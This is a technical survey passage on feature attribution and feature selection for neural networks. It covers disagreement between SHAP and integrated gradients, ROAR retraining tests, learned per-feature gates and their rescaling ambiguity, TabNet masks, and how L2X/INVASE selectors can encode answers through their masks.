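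The theorem is a worst-case result, but Bilodeau and colleagues also report failures on average in experiments with eight standard data sets. The attributions can still be correct. In the first three rows of the table, for example, 2 is the correct difference from the baseline. A lender comparing a rejected applicant with a typical successful one wants that kind of difference, but an applicant who asks whether a slightly higher income would help needs a direct test of the network.

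*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different limit, that scores for single features fail on very simple functions with only one group of correlated features. It finds that scores for groups of features can succeed there. Shuffling correlated columns together follows the same idea.

### When methods disagree

Analysts often run several methods on the same prediction and get different answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen them disagree. The data scientists paid most attention to the top five or ten features, their order, and whether each pushed the prediction up or down. Nearly all said that raw scores from different methods could not be compared.

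Krishna and colleagues defined six measures of how closely two explanations agree. Suppose one method attributes a loan refusal to bankruptcy, income and debt, in that order, and another to bankruptcy, debt and age. Two of the three features match, so the feature agreement is 2/3. Only bankruptcy is in the same position, so the rank agreement is 1/3. The researchers tested six methods on four data sets and found that disagreement was common for many kinds of model, including neural networks. In a separate survey of 24 data scientists, 86% of the responses described either an arbitrary rule for choosing between explanations, such as using a favourite method, or no way to choose.

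Two methods can give different scores without either being wrong. Marginal and conditional SHAP, for example, can differ only because they fill in the unknown features differently. An analyst who first decides what the explanation is for can rule out some methods before running them.

Two methods can agree because they share a flaw, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is faithful to the network. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that different methods agree about them. That might make a network easier to explain, but it doesn't help explain one already in use.

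### Removing features and retraining

One way to test an attribution method is to remove the features it ranks highest and measure how much accuracy falls. But accuracy can also fall because the damaged inputs are unlike anything the network was trained on. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant value. The accuracy of a network trained on normal photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on the damaged photographs reached 63.53%, so most of the useful information was still there.

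The researchers proposed ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) to test how well attribution methods rank pixels by importance. For each training and test image, the method ranks the pixels, and the researchers replace a set share of the highest-ranked ones with the average colour. They then train a new network from scratch on the altered images. The better the ranking, the more the new network's accuracy should fall. The experiments covered 18 methods and three image collections, with five training runs for each setting.

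Three basic methods (plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) did worse than removing pixels at random, at every share of pixels tested and on all three collections. They did no better than a simple edge detector that doesn't use the network. Two methods did far better than random. Both compute attribution scores for several noisy copies of an image, and one averages the squared scores while the other takes their variance.

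These results made people more sceptical of attributions, but they don't show directly that integrated gradients misdescribes a network, because ROAR tests a retrained network, which may use different pixels from the original. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network. If accuracy doesn't fall, the pixels may have been useless, or others may have carried the same information.

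ROAR applies retraining ablation to whole sets of features, so it measures whether a ranking finds information that the remaining features cannot replace. If f = x₁ and the columns x₁ and x₂ are identical, ROAR cannot distinguish a correct explanation that ranks x₁ first from an incorrect one that ranks x₂ first. A good ranking computed without the network could also pass the test. The pattern of removed pixels depends on the image and the original network, so the shape of the gaps might leak information to the new network.

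### Tests on tabular data

In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) tested attribution methods on networks with four hidden layers, using artificial tables with 5,000 rows, 20 features and three classes. Either five or six of the features affected the class, and the rest were noise. Katakam wrote the rules that generated the classes and could therefore calculate how much each feature should contribute in each case.

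Katakam's own method, AGOP-IxG, multiplies the gradient by a matrix that summarizes the network's gradients over the training data. This strengthens the directions in which the output varies consistently and removes the weakest ones. The method then multiplies the result by each feature's distance from its average. The table shows the average rank correlation with the calculated contributions and the share of total attribution given to noise features.

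| Method | Correlation, linear rule | Correlation, interacting features | Noise share, linear rule | Noise share, interacting features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71 | 0.53 | 7% | 40% |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.47 | 16% | 50% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.43 | 25% | 53% |
| Gradient times input | 0.52 | 0.43 | 30% | 54% |
| LIME | 0.70 | 0.23 | 17% | 63% |

If credit were spread evenly across all features, the noise features would get 75% of it under the linear rule and 70% with interacting features. LIME gave them close to that share on the harder task, where features interact. It fits a straight line around each case, which suits the linear rule but few others.

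These scores compare each attribution with the rule behind the data, not with what the network computes. On the harder task, the network correctly classified every training case, including those whose class had been changed by random noise, but only 84% of new cases. It must have memorized some training cases, probably using the noise features to tell them apart, so some of the credit SHAP gave those features may be accurate. Katakam left out misclassified cases for a related reason, but the network could also have used noise features in cases it got right.

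Katakam also ran ROAR on two real tabular datasets, one on census incomes and one on credit card defaults. The results for all five methods were within about 2.5% of each other. LIME did best on the credit data, despite its poor results on the nonlinear artificial tasks. The published scores are areas under a curve, which can be converted to average accuracies. Accuracy on the census data started at 81.5% and averaged between 78.8% and 80.1% as Katakam removed up to half the features. The test separated the methods poorly because retraining made up for most of the loss whichever ranking was used.

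Tests that keep the model fixed have a different weakness, as they can favour methods that resemble the test. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, compared three methods on 32 data sets, using logistic regression and two kinds of tree ensemble but no neural networks. One test measured the correlation between the attributions and the change in the prediction when features were replaced with a baseline value. Depending on the models' accuracy, the average correlation was 0.79 to 0.99 for feature ablation, 0.21 to 0.57 for SHAP and −0.10 to 0.50 for LIME. Feature ablation was bound to do well because it computes its scores by making the same replacement. When the researchers instead removed features cumulatively, in order of importance, the three methods scored nearly the same.

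In *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026) tested a neural network trained on 208 records about malnutrition in Madagascar. They replaced the three features that LIME ranked highest, out of 83, with their averages, and calculated 1 minus the relative change in the output. They then did the same for SHAP's top three. The result was 0.984 for LIME and 0.839 for SHAP. They treat the higher number as better, but by their formula a higher number means the output changed less. Replacing LIME's top three changed the output by only 1.6%, while replacing SHAP's changed it by 16%, so SHAP's top three mattered more to this network.

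Importance scores have also agreed only modestly with the results of direct interventions outside tabular data. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) examines 116 patterns extracted from a language model's internal activity. Scores from SHAP and integrated gradients correlated at only 0.26 to 0.28 with the effects of changing those patterns. The correlations were statistically significant, but the scores did not reliably predict the direction of the effects.

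## One learned weight per feature

The scores can also be part of the network. The network multiplies each feature by a single trainable number, called a gate, before the first hidden layer, and people read the trained gates as a ranking of the features. The ranking is global because the gates are the same for every row, unlike masks that a model computes for each input.

### The feature selection layer

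Figueroa Barraza and colleagues designed their feature selection layer for predicting faults in machinery, where the features are sensor readings or quantities computed from them. The layer replaces each feature xᵢ with wᵢxᵢ, where the gate weight wᵢ lies between 0 and 1. It adds no constants and doesn't mix features, so a network with 100 features gains only 100 trainable numbers.

Every gate starts at 1/n, where n is the number of features, because the method assumes no prior knowledge of which features matter. Backpropagation then adjusts the gates along with the other weights. After training, the analyst ranks the features by their gate values.

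The training program adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

r = λ · |w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ − 1|

where λ sets the penalty's strength. Gates of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 add up to 1.5, so they cost 0.5λ. The penalty is meant to make the features compete, and to stop all the gates from drifting to 1 or shrinking towards 0.

Figueroa Barraza and colleagues also expect the penalty to push the gates of irrelevant features to exactly zero, as LASSO does with coefficients. The formula gives little reason to expect this. LASSO's penalty always falls when a coefficient shrinks, but this one depends only on the total, so gates of (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) both have a penalty of zero. When the total is above 1, the penalty pushes every gate down at the same rate, and it stops once the total reaches 1. In their bearing network, λ was one millionth, so even if all 100 gates had risen to 1, the penalty would have been only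 about 0.0001. For another data set, the published settings give a λ of 20,000, although the text says that λ lies between 0 and 1, so one of the two is probably wrong.

### Tests on bearings, engines and a gas plant

To test a ranking, the researchers kept its top n features, masked the rest in the test data and measured how well the trained network still performed. They repeated this for every n from 1 to the number of features N, and summarized the results in a ranking quality score:

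RQS = (1·PM₁ + 2·PM₂ + … + N·PM_N) / (PM_max · N(N + 1)/2)

PMₙ is the performance with the top n features, relative to that of an ungated network with all the features, and PM_max is the highest value it reaches. A ranking scores 1 if the first feature alone gives peak performance and adding the others never lowers it.

The factor n gives large subsets most of the weight. With 100 features, the first ten subsets together count for 1.1% of the score. A ranking would still score 0.92 if the network were useless with the top 28 features or fewer and perfect with 29 or more. The score therefore depends little on the order of the top few features, which the data scientists interviewed by Krishna and colleagues paid most attention to.

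In the bearing test, the network had to recognize 12 conditions of a ball bearing from 100 vibration features.

| Source of the ranking | Features needed for 95% of peak performance | RQS |
|---|---|---|
| Gate weights | 29 | 0.975 |
| ReliefF | 63 | 0.863 |
| Random forest | 80 | 0.835 |
| Mutual information | 85 | 0.722 |
| AFS, larger version | 87 | 0.747 |
| AFS, smaller version | 92 | 0.713 |

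ReliefF scores a feature by how well it separates neighbouring cases of different classes. AFS is an earlier method that also learns scores inside a network, using a small attention module for each feature.

The gap between 29 and 80 is not decisive because the two numbers come from different networks. Figueroa Barraza and colleagues tested the gate ranking on the network with the gates, and the forest's ranking on a separately trained network without them. An ordinary network with 100 overlapping vibration features may rely on most of them, so masking 70 would hurt it under any ranking. The gates may have led their network to rely on fewer features, in which case the gap reflects the network more than the ranking. Testing the gate ranking on the ungated network and the forest's ranking on the gated one would separate these two effects. A permutation ranking of the ungated network would also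 have shown how few features that network needs. Figueroa Barraza and colleagues left out SHAP and LIME because their scores can change with the data used to compute them.

The AFS results somewhat favour the gates. An ungated network compared with itself must score exactly 1 when all features are present. AFS scored 0.9997 on the bearings and 1.05 on one of the engine data sets, so its results seem to come from its own networks. It still needed 87 or 92 features, which suggests that testing a ranking on its own network doesn't guarantee a good result. The gated network is also the right one to test if the aim is to explain it. It kept 95% of its performance with 29 features, so those features contain most of the information it needs.

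The engine data are simulated readings from 14 turbofan sensors, used to predict how much life an engine has left. The first data set has one operating condition and one type of fault. On it, the network needed the top 9 features of the gate ranking to reach 95% of peak performance, and the top 12 of the forest's. The second data set has six operating conditions and two types of fault. On it, the network needed all 14 features with each of the six rankings, and the quality scores were between 0.152 and 0.175. A ranking that left the network useless until the last feature was added would score 0.133. Figueroa Barraza and colleagues suggest that a sensor's importance may change with the operating condition, so that no single ranking fits every case. If so, the problem affects every method that learns one score per feature.

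At a plant that removes carbon dioxide from natural gas, the gate ranking and the forest ranking both needed 8 of 10 features. The feature with the lowest gate was a temperature difference that the network could compute from two other columns.

### Other ways to learn one score per feature

*Dropout Feature Ranking for Deep Learning Models* uses random switches instead of multipliers, and fits them to a network that someone has already trained. A switch zⱼ is 1 if feature j stays and 0 if the program replaces its value with zero. The program learns how often to drop each feature by minimizing the average, over rows and random switches, of

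−log p(y | x₁z₁, …, x_d z_d) + λ · (z₁ + … + z_d)

where p is the probability that the network gives to the known answer y. The first term rises when the network loses something it needs, and the second charges λ for every feature that stays. A low dropout rate means high importance. In a simulation with 40 useful features of graded strength and 60 noise features, this ranked the features about as well as a random forest did.

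If the switches are independent, the average loss is linear in each dropout rate when the other rates are held fixed. A linear function is lowest at one end of its range, so there is always a best solution in which each feature is either always kept or always dropped. The exact objective therefore selects a set of features. The intermediate dropout rates that order the features come from the smooth approximation used in training and from when training stops.

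*Feature selection using Stochastic Gates* (2018) trains the switches and the network together. At each training step, the gate for feature j is

zⱼ = max(0, min(1, μⱼ + noise))

where μⱼ is trainable and starts at 0.5, and the noise is normal with a fixed standard deviation σ. The objective is the prediction loss plus a charge for the expected number of open gates:

loss + λ · [Φ(μ₁/σ) + … + Φ(μ_d/σ)]

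Φ(μⱼ/σ) is the probability that the noise leaves gate j above zero. If σ is 0.5, a gate with μ = 0.5 is open 84% of the time and one with μ = −0.5 is open 16% of the time. Because a rejected feature's gate still opens occasionally, training can recover the feature if it is useful. After training, the program removes the noise and clips μⱼ to between 0 and 1. On the artificial data sets, every gate ended at 0 or 1.

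In a test on breast cancer survival, the method kept 2 of 221 features. Its concordance index, which measures how well a model orders patients by survival time, was 0.633. A similar network with all the features reached 0.612, and a survival forest reached 0.626. On artificial tables with 5 informative features out of 500, the method ranked the informative features about as well as tree-based methods but was better at deciding which features to discard. *GRAFT* (2026) uses the same gates in a newer survival model. It draws one mask for a whole batch of patients, so that the gates learn which features matter across the population.

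Lemhadri, Ruan and colleagues (2019), in *LassoNet*, add a direct linear connection from each feature to the output. The prediction is

θ₁x₁ + … + θ_d x_d + g(x)

where g is an ordinary network. Training minimizes

loss + λ · (|θ₁| + … + |θ_d|), subject to |Wⱼₖ| ≤ M · |θⱼ| for every neuron k

where Wⱼₖ is the weight from feature j to neuron k of the first hidden layer. The linear weight θⱼ limits what the network can do with the feature. If M is 10 and θⱼ is 0.02, none of the feature's first-layer weights can exceed 0.2. With M = 0 the model is plain LASSO, and with a very large M it is nearly an unrestricted network.

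Training starts with all the features and gradually raises λ, which removes features until none are left. Lemhadri and colleagues added 13 columns of random noise to the 13 real features of the Boston housing data. Test error was lowest with 13 features, 12 of them real.

The dual-net method of Wojtas and Chen has no gates to read. Its operator network makes predictions from masked inputs, and its selector network forecasts how well the operator will do with each mask. Their losses are

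- operator: the average prediction loss over rows and candidate masks
- selector: half the average, over masks, of (forecast − operator's average loss with that mask)²

The operator first trains on random masks that each keep a fixed number of features. The two networks then train alternately. The selector trains on the operator's results, the program uses the selector's gradients to propose better masks and randomly varies some of them, and the operator trains on the new masks. A feature's final score is the rate at which the selector's prediction changes as that feature's entry in the best mask changes.

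These scores therefore describe the selector, a kind of surrogate for the operator, and are only as accurate as its predictions. The selector also learns from masks of zeros and ones, whereas the gradient describes a small step towards a value in between.

On a task with 102 features of DNA regions, Wojtas and Chen found that their method's top features were similar to those from an older deep method, which puts an L1 penalty on one gate per feature. Both lists differed clearly from the forest's. Since all the models had similar accuracy, this is another sign that a forest's ranking can miss features that networks use, although two networks can also share a bias.

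### One function, many sets of gates

Wojtas and Chen remark that treating shrunken weights as importance has a theoretical justification only in linear models. For gates there is a more basic difficulty. A neuron in the first hidden layer computes

a = f(v₁w₁x₁ + v₂w₂x₂ + … + b)

where wⱼ is the gate for feature j and vⱼ is the neuron's own weight for it. The gate and the weight appear only as a product. If someone multiplies a gate by c and divides that feature's weight in every first-layer neuron by c, all the products stay the same. The network then gives the same output as before for every possible input.

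A model with a single linear neuron is enough to show what this does to a ranking.

| Gates | Next-layer weights | Function |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 and 9 | 0.9x₁ + 0.9x₂ |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.8 and 1.8 | 0.9x₁ + 0.9x₂ |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 9 and 1 | 0.9x₁ + 0.9x₂ |

The gates add up to 1 in every row, so the 2021 penalty is always zero and can't favour one row over another. If x₁ and x₂ are independent and equally spread out, the model relies on both equally, but x₁ ranks far ahead in the first row and x₂ ranks far ahead in the last. Any function can be paired with any set of positive gates in this way. Integrated gradients gives the same scores to any two networks that compute the same function, but their gate weights can differ.

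*Dropout Feature Ranking for Deep Learning Models* raises a similar objection to the older method with L1 gates. Those gates are not confined to between 0 and 1, so a gate can amplify its input, and the rest of the network then has to compensate. Confining the gates prevents the amplification, but the next layer can still use large weights to make up for a small gate.

For some networks, the gates create the ambiguity. Dinh and Ho (2020), in *Consistent feature selection for neural networks via Adaptive Group Lasso*, cite a theorem that two networks with one hidden layer of tanh neurons, none of them superfluous, compute the same function only if one can be turned into the other by reordering neurons and flipping signs. The function therefore determines the sizes of the first-layer weights, but adding a layer of gates removes this property. Networks with ReLU neurons, which Figueroa Barraza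 and colleagues used, allow similar rescaling between layers even without gates.

On-off masks mostly avoid the problem, because no change in the next layer can restore a feature that the mask has replaced with zero. LassoNet's linear weights are still affected. A feature with a small θⱼ can have a strong effect if later layers amplify it, so the sizes of the nonzero weights don't reliably rank the features.

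### Penalties that restore the order

Training is biased toward some of the equivalent sets of gates. With very small steps of plain gradient descent and no penalties, the square of a gate minus the sum of its squared next-layer weights stays constant. The gates all start at the same value, and the next-layer weights start at similar sizes. A feature whose gate has large products with those weights after training therefore tends to have a large gate. Larger steps, adaptive optimizers and limits on the gates weaken this tendency.

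The right penalties give a firmer answer. Suppose that a gate w feeds a single neuron through a weight v, and that the function requires their product to be p. Put an L1 penalty αw on the gate and weight decay βv² on the next layer. Since v = p/w, the total penalty is

αw + βp²/w²

It is lowest where its slope is zero, which gives

w³ = (2β/α) · p²

The cube of the gate is proportional to the square of the product, so a feature with a larger product now always gets a larger gate. If one product is 8 times another, its gate is 4 times as large. When a gate feeds several neurons, the sum of the squared products replaces the single squared product.

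The same rule holds if the gates must add up to 1 and the next layer has weight decay. Two features with products of 8 and 1 then get gates of 0.8 and 0.2. Adding weight decay could therefore give the 2021 layer a well-defined order, but the settings that Figueroa Barraza and colleagues published don't include any.

This only makes the gates follow the size of the first-layer products. In a linear model whose features are independent and on the same scale, ranking the features by that size also ranks them by how much the model relies on them. In a deep network, however, later layers can cancel a large product or amplify a small one.

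The penalties also change how a network treats overlapping features. With the best gate for each product p, the combined penalty is proportional to p^(2/3). If two identical columns must have a combined effect of p, splitting it equally makes the penalty 2 × (1/2)^(2/3) = 1.26 times as large as using one column, so training tends to end up using only one. The gates then correctly show which copy the network uses, but another training run may end up with the other. In the dropout paper's simulations, both L1 methods, LASSO and the older gate method, ranked correlated features poorly for this reason.

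### A gate of exactly zero

If a gate is fixed at zero, its feature contributes 0 · x = 0 for every value of x, so changing the feature cannot change the prediction for any row, including the impossible rows that scrambling creates. The model's reliance on the feature is exactly 1, and the feature's marginal Shapley value is 0. Rescaling doesn't change this, since c · 0 = 0. A gate fixed at zero therefore proves that the model doesn't use the feature, which is a stronger result than a permutation test on a finite table can give.

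LassoNet gives the same guarantee in a different way. If θⱼ is zero, the constraint forces all of the feature's first-layer weights to zero, so the feature cannot affect the output through either the skip connection or the hidden layers.

The guarantee requires an exact zero in the model that makes the predictions, because a gate of 0.001 followed by a weight of 1,000 passes the feature on unchanged. *Feature selection using Stochastic Gates* points out that an L1 penalty under ordinary gradient descent does not produce exact zeros, so people usually apply a cutoff afterwards. Dinh and Ho discard a feature when the combined size of its first-layer weights is below 0.001, and the stochastic gates paper suggests a cutoff such as 0.5 when the signal is weak. With either cutoff, someone has to set the small values to zero in the final model and check that it still predicts well.

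The learned weight also applies only to the column itself. At the gas plant, closing the gate on the temperature difference would not stop the network from calculating the difference from the two temperatures. An open gate doesn't prove that the network uses a feature, because later weights may cancel its effect.

Dinh and Ho have proved for one case that training selects the right features. Instead of using gates, their method penalizes all the first-layer weights of a feature as a group, in two stages. The first stage trains a network and records the size sⱼ of each feature's group of weights. The second stage trains again, with each group's penalty divided by sⱼ raised to a power γ. If γ is 2, a feature whose size was 2 in the first stage gets a multiplier of 1/4, and one whose size was 0.1 gets a multiplier of 100, so the weaker feature's penalty is 400 times as strong.

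As the amount of data grows, the probability that this method keeps exactly the features that the true function uses approaches 1. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer of tanh neurons and assumes that a network of the same form generated the data. In simulations with 1,000 rows, the ordinary one-stage penalty failed to discard irrelevant features as soon as the outcome contained noise, and the two-stage version did much better. Dinh and Ho note that the task has no definite answer if different sets of inputs can produce the same function. For example, if columns x₁ and x₂ are identical, the function can use either one.

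On real data, the selected features can vary from run to run. Dinh and Ho applied their method 100 times to a survey in which 170 people from Turkey, about half of them divorced, rated 54 statements about their marriage. The method selected five statements in more than 75 of the runs, and no other statement in more than 50. A network using only those five predicted divorce with 98.1% accuracy, compared with 97.7% using all 54. *Adversarial LassoNet* (2026) criticizes LassoNet for selecting features by predictive performance alone, and tries to make the selection more stable.

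### Gates on a frozen network

The 2021 layer can't explain an existing network, because it has to train with the network from the start. *Post-Hoc Feature Selection Layer for Neural Networks Interpretability* (Suwa, Silveira e Silva and Grisci, 2026) puts the gates in front of a trained network, freezes the network's weights and trains only the gates. Each gate starts at 1, so the network initially behaves as before. The paper also replaces the penalty on the sum with an ordinary L1 penalty and prevents the gates from becoming negative.

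Freezing the network solves the rescaling problem because the next layer can no longer compensate. A gate of 0.5 now halves the input that the original network receives.

In an artificial data set with 3,000 rows, 30 of the 100 features were informative. On average, about 27 of the frozen network's 30 highest gates (90.6%) belonged to informative features. The jointly trained layer found all 30, and attribution methods such as integrated gradients found between 96% and 99% on the frozen network. A network may also use noise features, which would lower these scores, but the attribution methods examined the same frozen network, so its use of noise is unlikely to account for most of the gap. With TabPFN in place of an ordinary network, the gates and SHAP both recovered 96.6%.

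Suwa and colleagues measured stability by repeating the procedure on overlapping portions of the data. They compared the resulting lists of top features using the Jaccard index, the number of features two lists share divided by the number that appear in either.

| Method | Artificial data, top 30 | Liver cancer data, top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gates on a frozen network | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| Jointly trained gates | 1.00 | 0.17 |
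| Integrated gradients | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Feature ablation | 0.96 | 0.26 |

The liver data have 22,284 gene measurements from only 48 samples. An index of 0.47 means two lists of 100 genes share about 64, while 0.17 means they share about 30. The full rankings were much less stable than the top lists. Across all genes, the rank correlation between repetitions was 0.09 for the frozen network's gates and 0.02 for the jointly trained ones, compared with about 0.65 for integrated gradients. The gates may select a fairly consistent group of genes, but the order of the rest is close to arbitrary.

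A bigger concern is that the gates describe a modified network rather than the original. Adding them changed the network's accuracy from 97.6% to 97.3% on spam emails, from 80.0% to 82.7% on the liver data and from 94.5% to 97.0% on breast cancer types. A model that is more accurate than the original must make some different predictions. Suwa and colleagues write that the gates learn from "the original model's learned outputs", but when they describe the training, they don't specify whether the loss compares the new predictions with those outputs or with the known answers. The gains in accuracy suggest that it uses the known answers.

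The choice can reverse the conclusion, as the earlier example of the badly trained model f = x₁ + 0.5x₃ shows, where x₃ is a column of pure noise. Freeze the model, add gates w₁ and w₃, and set the L1 penalty's strength to 0.1. Leaving out constants, the two possible objectives are

- matching the known answers: (1 − w₁)² + 0.25w₃² + 0.1(w₁ + w₃)
- matching the model's own outputs: (1 − w₁)² + 0.25(1 − w₃)² + 0.1(w₁ + w₃)

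The first is lowest at w₁ = 0.95 and w₃ = 0, and the second at w₁ = 0.95 and w₃ = 0.8. Gates trained on the known answers therefore switch off x₃, although it affects every prediction of the original model. Switching off x₃ would repair the model well but would wrongly explain how the original works. With w₃ = 0, the repaired model is guaranteed to ignore x₃ as long as the gates stay in place. Suwa and colleagues mention that users can remove the layer after the analysis, which would remove this guarantee. Dropout ranking can also switch off x₃, because its loss uses the known answers.

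Suwa and colleagues also ran a more direct check, setting the highest-ranked features to zero in the original network, which has no gates. Performance fell sharply once they removed the top 2 features in one artificial data set, the top 30 in another and the top 2,000 words in the spam data. So the gates find features that the original network needs. The other attribution methods produced similar drops, so the test gives no reason to prefer the gates.

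### Masks that preserve the model's predictions

The problem with known answers goes away if the mask learns to reproduce the model's own predictions. Levi-Yosefi, Agmon and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning*, tested a method of this kind on relational databases, which consist of several linked tables. It learns one number mⱼ between 0 and 1 for each column by minimizing

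average loss(original prediction, prediction with masked data) + λ · (m₁ + … + m_N)

The method masks a value by mixing it with one drawn at random from the same column, in proportions mⱼ and 1 − mⱼ.

The researchers compared this mask with three other methods: replacing one column at a time with a typical value, and two approximations of Shapley values. They used two types of network on eight prediction tasks, with data on clinical trials, physics papers, Formula 1 races and social events. The other three methods often agreed closely, especially on tasks that involved predicting a quantity, but the learned mask often disagreed with them. On the quantity tasks, the mask also gave the maximum score to many more columns. For one Formula 1 task, all four methods gave a driver's past finishing positions the top score, but the mask's ranking listed that column fourth because several columns tied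 and the researchers broke ties alphabetically.

Levi-Yosefi and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to the mask's objective, which looks for a set of columns that together preserve the predictions, while the other methods give each column an individual contribution. A linear model shows how the ties can arise. Suppose that the features are independent with a variance of 1, that the loss is the squared difference between the two predictions, and that a feature has a weight of a. The best mask value is then

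m = 1 − λ/(4a²)

or 0 if this is negative. If λ is 0.1, features with weights of 3, 2 and 1 get scores of 0.997, 0.994 and 0.975, and a feature with a weight of 0.15 gets 0. Scrambling the first feature changes the predictions nine times as much as scrambling the third, measured by squared difference, but their mask scores are almost equal. The order is still correct in this simple case, but small errors in training could easily change it.

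Levi-Yosefi and colleagues also tested how much the predictions changed when they removed the top columns or kept only those. Two methods could perform about equally well on these tests even when their lists differed noticeably. On one clinical trial task, for example, the mask and one of the Shapley approximations had a ranking similarity of 0.68 (where 1 is complete agreement) for the top 20% of columns, yet nearly the same test results. The median running time for replacing one column at a time was about a ninth of that for the faster Shapley approximation. For ranking individual columns, replacing one at a time seems a better first choice than a learned mask. The mask is more useful for finding a small set of columns that can reproduce the model's predictions.

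## Masks chosen separately for each input

A single weight per feature applies to the whole table, so it cannot show that a model uses different features for different cases. Suppose a hospital predicts complications in patients with chest pain from three yes-or-no features: whether a blood test for troponin (a sign of heart injury), a heart scan and a chest X-ray are each abnormal. When the troponin is abnormal, the outcome matches the heart scan 90% of the time and is unrelated to the X-ray. When the troponin is normal, the heart scan and X-ray swap roles. Each feature is abnormal in half the patients, independently of the others. The medical story is adapted from *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021), and the probabilities come from *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024).

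All three features matter across the table as a whole, so a network with one gate per feature needs all three gates open here. But only one of the two images matters for any one patient. Figueroa Barraza and colleagues suspected something similar in their engine data. A mask is a set of weights or on-off choices that the model computes separately for each row, so the model can keep the heart scan for one patient and the X-ray for the next.

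### TabNet

Arık and Pfister (2019), in *TabNet*, build masks into a single network for tables. The network works in several steps, typically between 3 and 10, and computes a new mask at each one. It multiplies the row's features by the mask, processes the result and splits the output into two parts. One part contributes to the prediction, and the other helps to compute the next mask. The mask at step i is

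M[i] = sparsemax(P[i−1] · h(a[i−1]))

where a[i−1] is the information passed on from the previous step, h is a small trainable function that turns it into one score per feature, and P[i−1] holds back features that earlier masks have already used.

Sparsemax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 by subtracting the same number from every score and replacing negative results with zero. For scores of 1.2, 0.9 and 0.1, it subtracts 0.55, which gives weights of 0.65, 0.35 and 0. For each feature, P is the product of (γ − mask value) over all earlier steps. If these weights were the first mask and γ = 1.5, the three features would have factors of 0.85, 1.15 and 1.5 at the next step, which favors the feature that had zero weight in the first mask.

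To get one set of importance scores for a row, Arık and Pfister add up the masks, giving each step a weight equal to the sum of its positive outputs. Suppose a second step has the mask (0, 0.2, 0.8), and the two steps have outputs of 3 and 1. The combined scores are

- (3 × 0.65 + 1 × 0) / 4 = 0.49 for the first feature
- (3 × 0.35 + 1 × 0.2) / 4 = 0.31 for the second
- (3 × 0 + 1 × 0.8) / 4 = 0.20 for the third

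Averaging these scores over all rows gives a global ranking. The step weights are only a rule of thumb, because the formula leaves out the trainable weight by which the network's last layer multiplies each output. A step with large outputs can therefore have little effect on the prediction.

In an artificial test, the eleventh feature decided whether the first two features or the next four determined the answer. TabNet's masks put weight on the eleventh feature and almost none on the irrelevant ones. To get masks this sharp, Arık and Pfister trained on 10 million rows, compared with 10,000 for their accuracy tests.

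"TabNet: Attentive Interpretable Tabular Learning" describes TabNet's ranking on census data as consistent with those of well-known methods. All of them ranked age first, but agreement further down was moderate. The published ranks for TabNet have a correlation of 0.64 with a SHAP ranking and 0.71 with a ranking from XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees. Marital status was second for SHAP and ninth for TabNet. Closer agreement with a different model such as XGBoost would not prove much.

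Arık and Pfister write that a feature with a mask value of zero should contribute nothing to the decision. This is true of the processing that follows the mask, but the feature may still have helped to compute the mask. TabNet computes its first mask from all the features, before masking any of them. A feature with a weight of zero in every mask can therefore still influence which other features the masks select.

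### Selectors and predictors

Other methods use two networks. A selector receives the whole row and chooses the mask, and a predictor receives only the masked row. L2X and INVASE are the two best-known methods of this kind.

*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduces L2X, which explains an already trained model. The selector picks k features, the program sets the rest to zero, and the predictor learns to reproduce the original model's output probabilities. Covert and colleagues therefore classify the predictor as a surrogate. It is unusual because it trains only on rows that the selector has masked. Once trained, the selector explains a new row in a single pass, while LIME and SHAP may need thousands of runs of the model.

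In INVASE (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019), the selector gives each feature a probability and switches it on at random with that probability, so the number of selected features can differ from row to row. A third network, which receives all the features, makes the selector's training less noisy but doesn't change which solution is best.

Jethani and colleagues show that L2X and INVASE have essentially the same objective. Both train the selector and the predictor together to maximize the average of

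log p(y | masked row) − λ · (number of features selected)

where p is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct answer y. L2X has a fixed limit of k features instead of the penalty. Choosing a feature is all or nothing, which backpropagation cannot handle, so during training L2X replaces the choice with a smooth random approximation called Gumbel-softmax.

As with gates on a frozen network, the answer y can come from the table or from a trained model, and Puli and colleagues point out that researchers often fail to distinguish the two. *Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) confirms that L2X explains the model, since its target comes from the fixed classifier.

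These methods also have a narrower aim than ranking features. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) notes that L2X looks for a small set of features that together produce a similar output, and doesn't rank every feature.

### Passing the answer through the mask

The shared objective allows the selector to pass information to the predictor through its choice of features, not only through their values. Jethani and colleagues proved that the selector can use this choice to pass on the answer.

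Suppose the input is a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit. The selector receives the whole image, so it can classify the digit itself. It could then use a different pixel to signal each of the ten digits. For a 7, it would reveal the pixel assigned to 7 and hide the other 783. The predictor could identify the digit from the revealed pixel's position, whatever its value, so all ten pixels could lie in a corner that is black in every image. A person who read the mask as an explanation would conclude that the model recognizes a 7 from one black pixel in the corner.

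The penalty encourages such codes. Selecting 30 informative pixels incurs a penalty of 30λ, whereas the code incurs a penalty of only λ and predicts just as well. A row with D features has D masks that reveal exactly one feature, plus the empty mask. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the features fully determine the class and there are at most D classes, the best solution never selects more than one feature per row.

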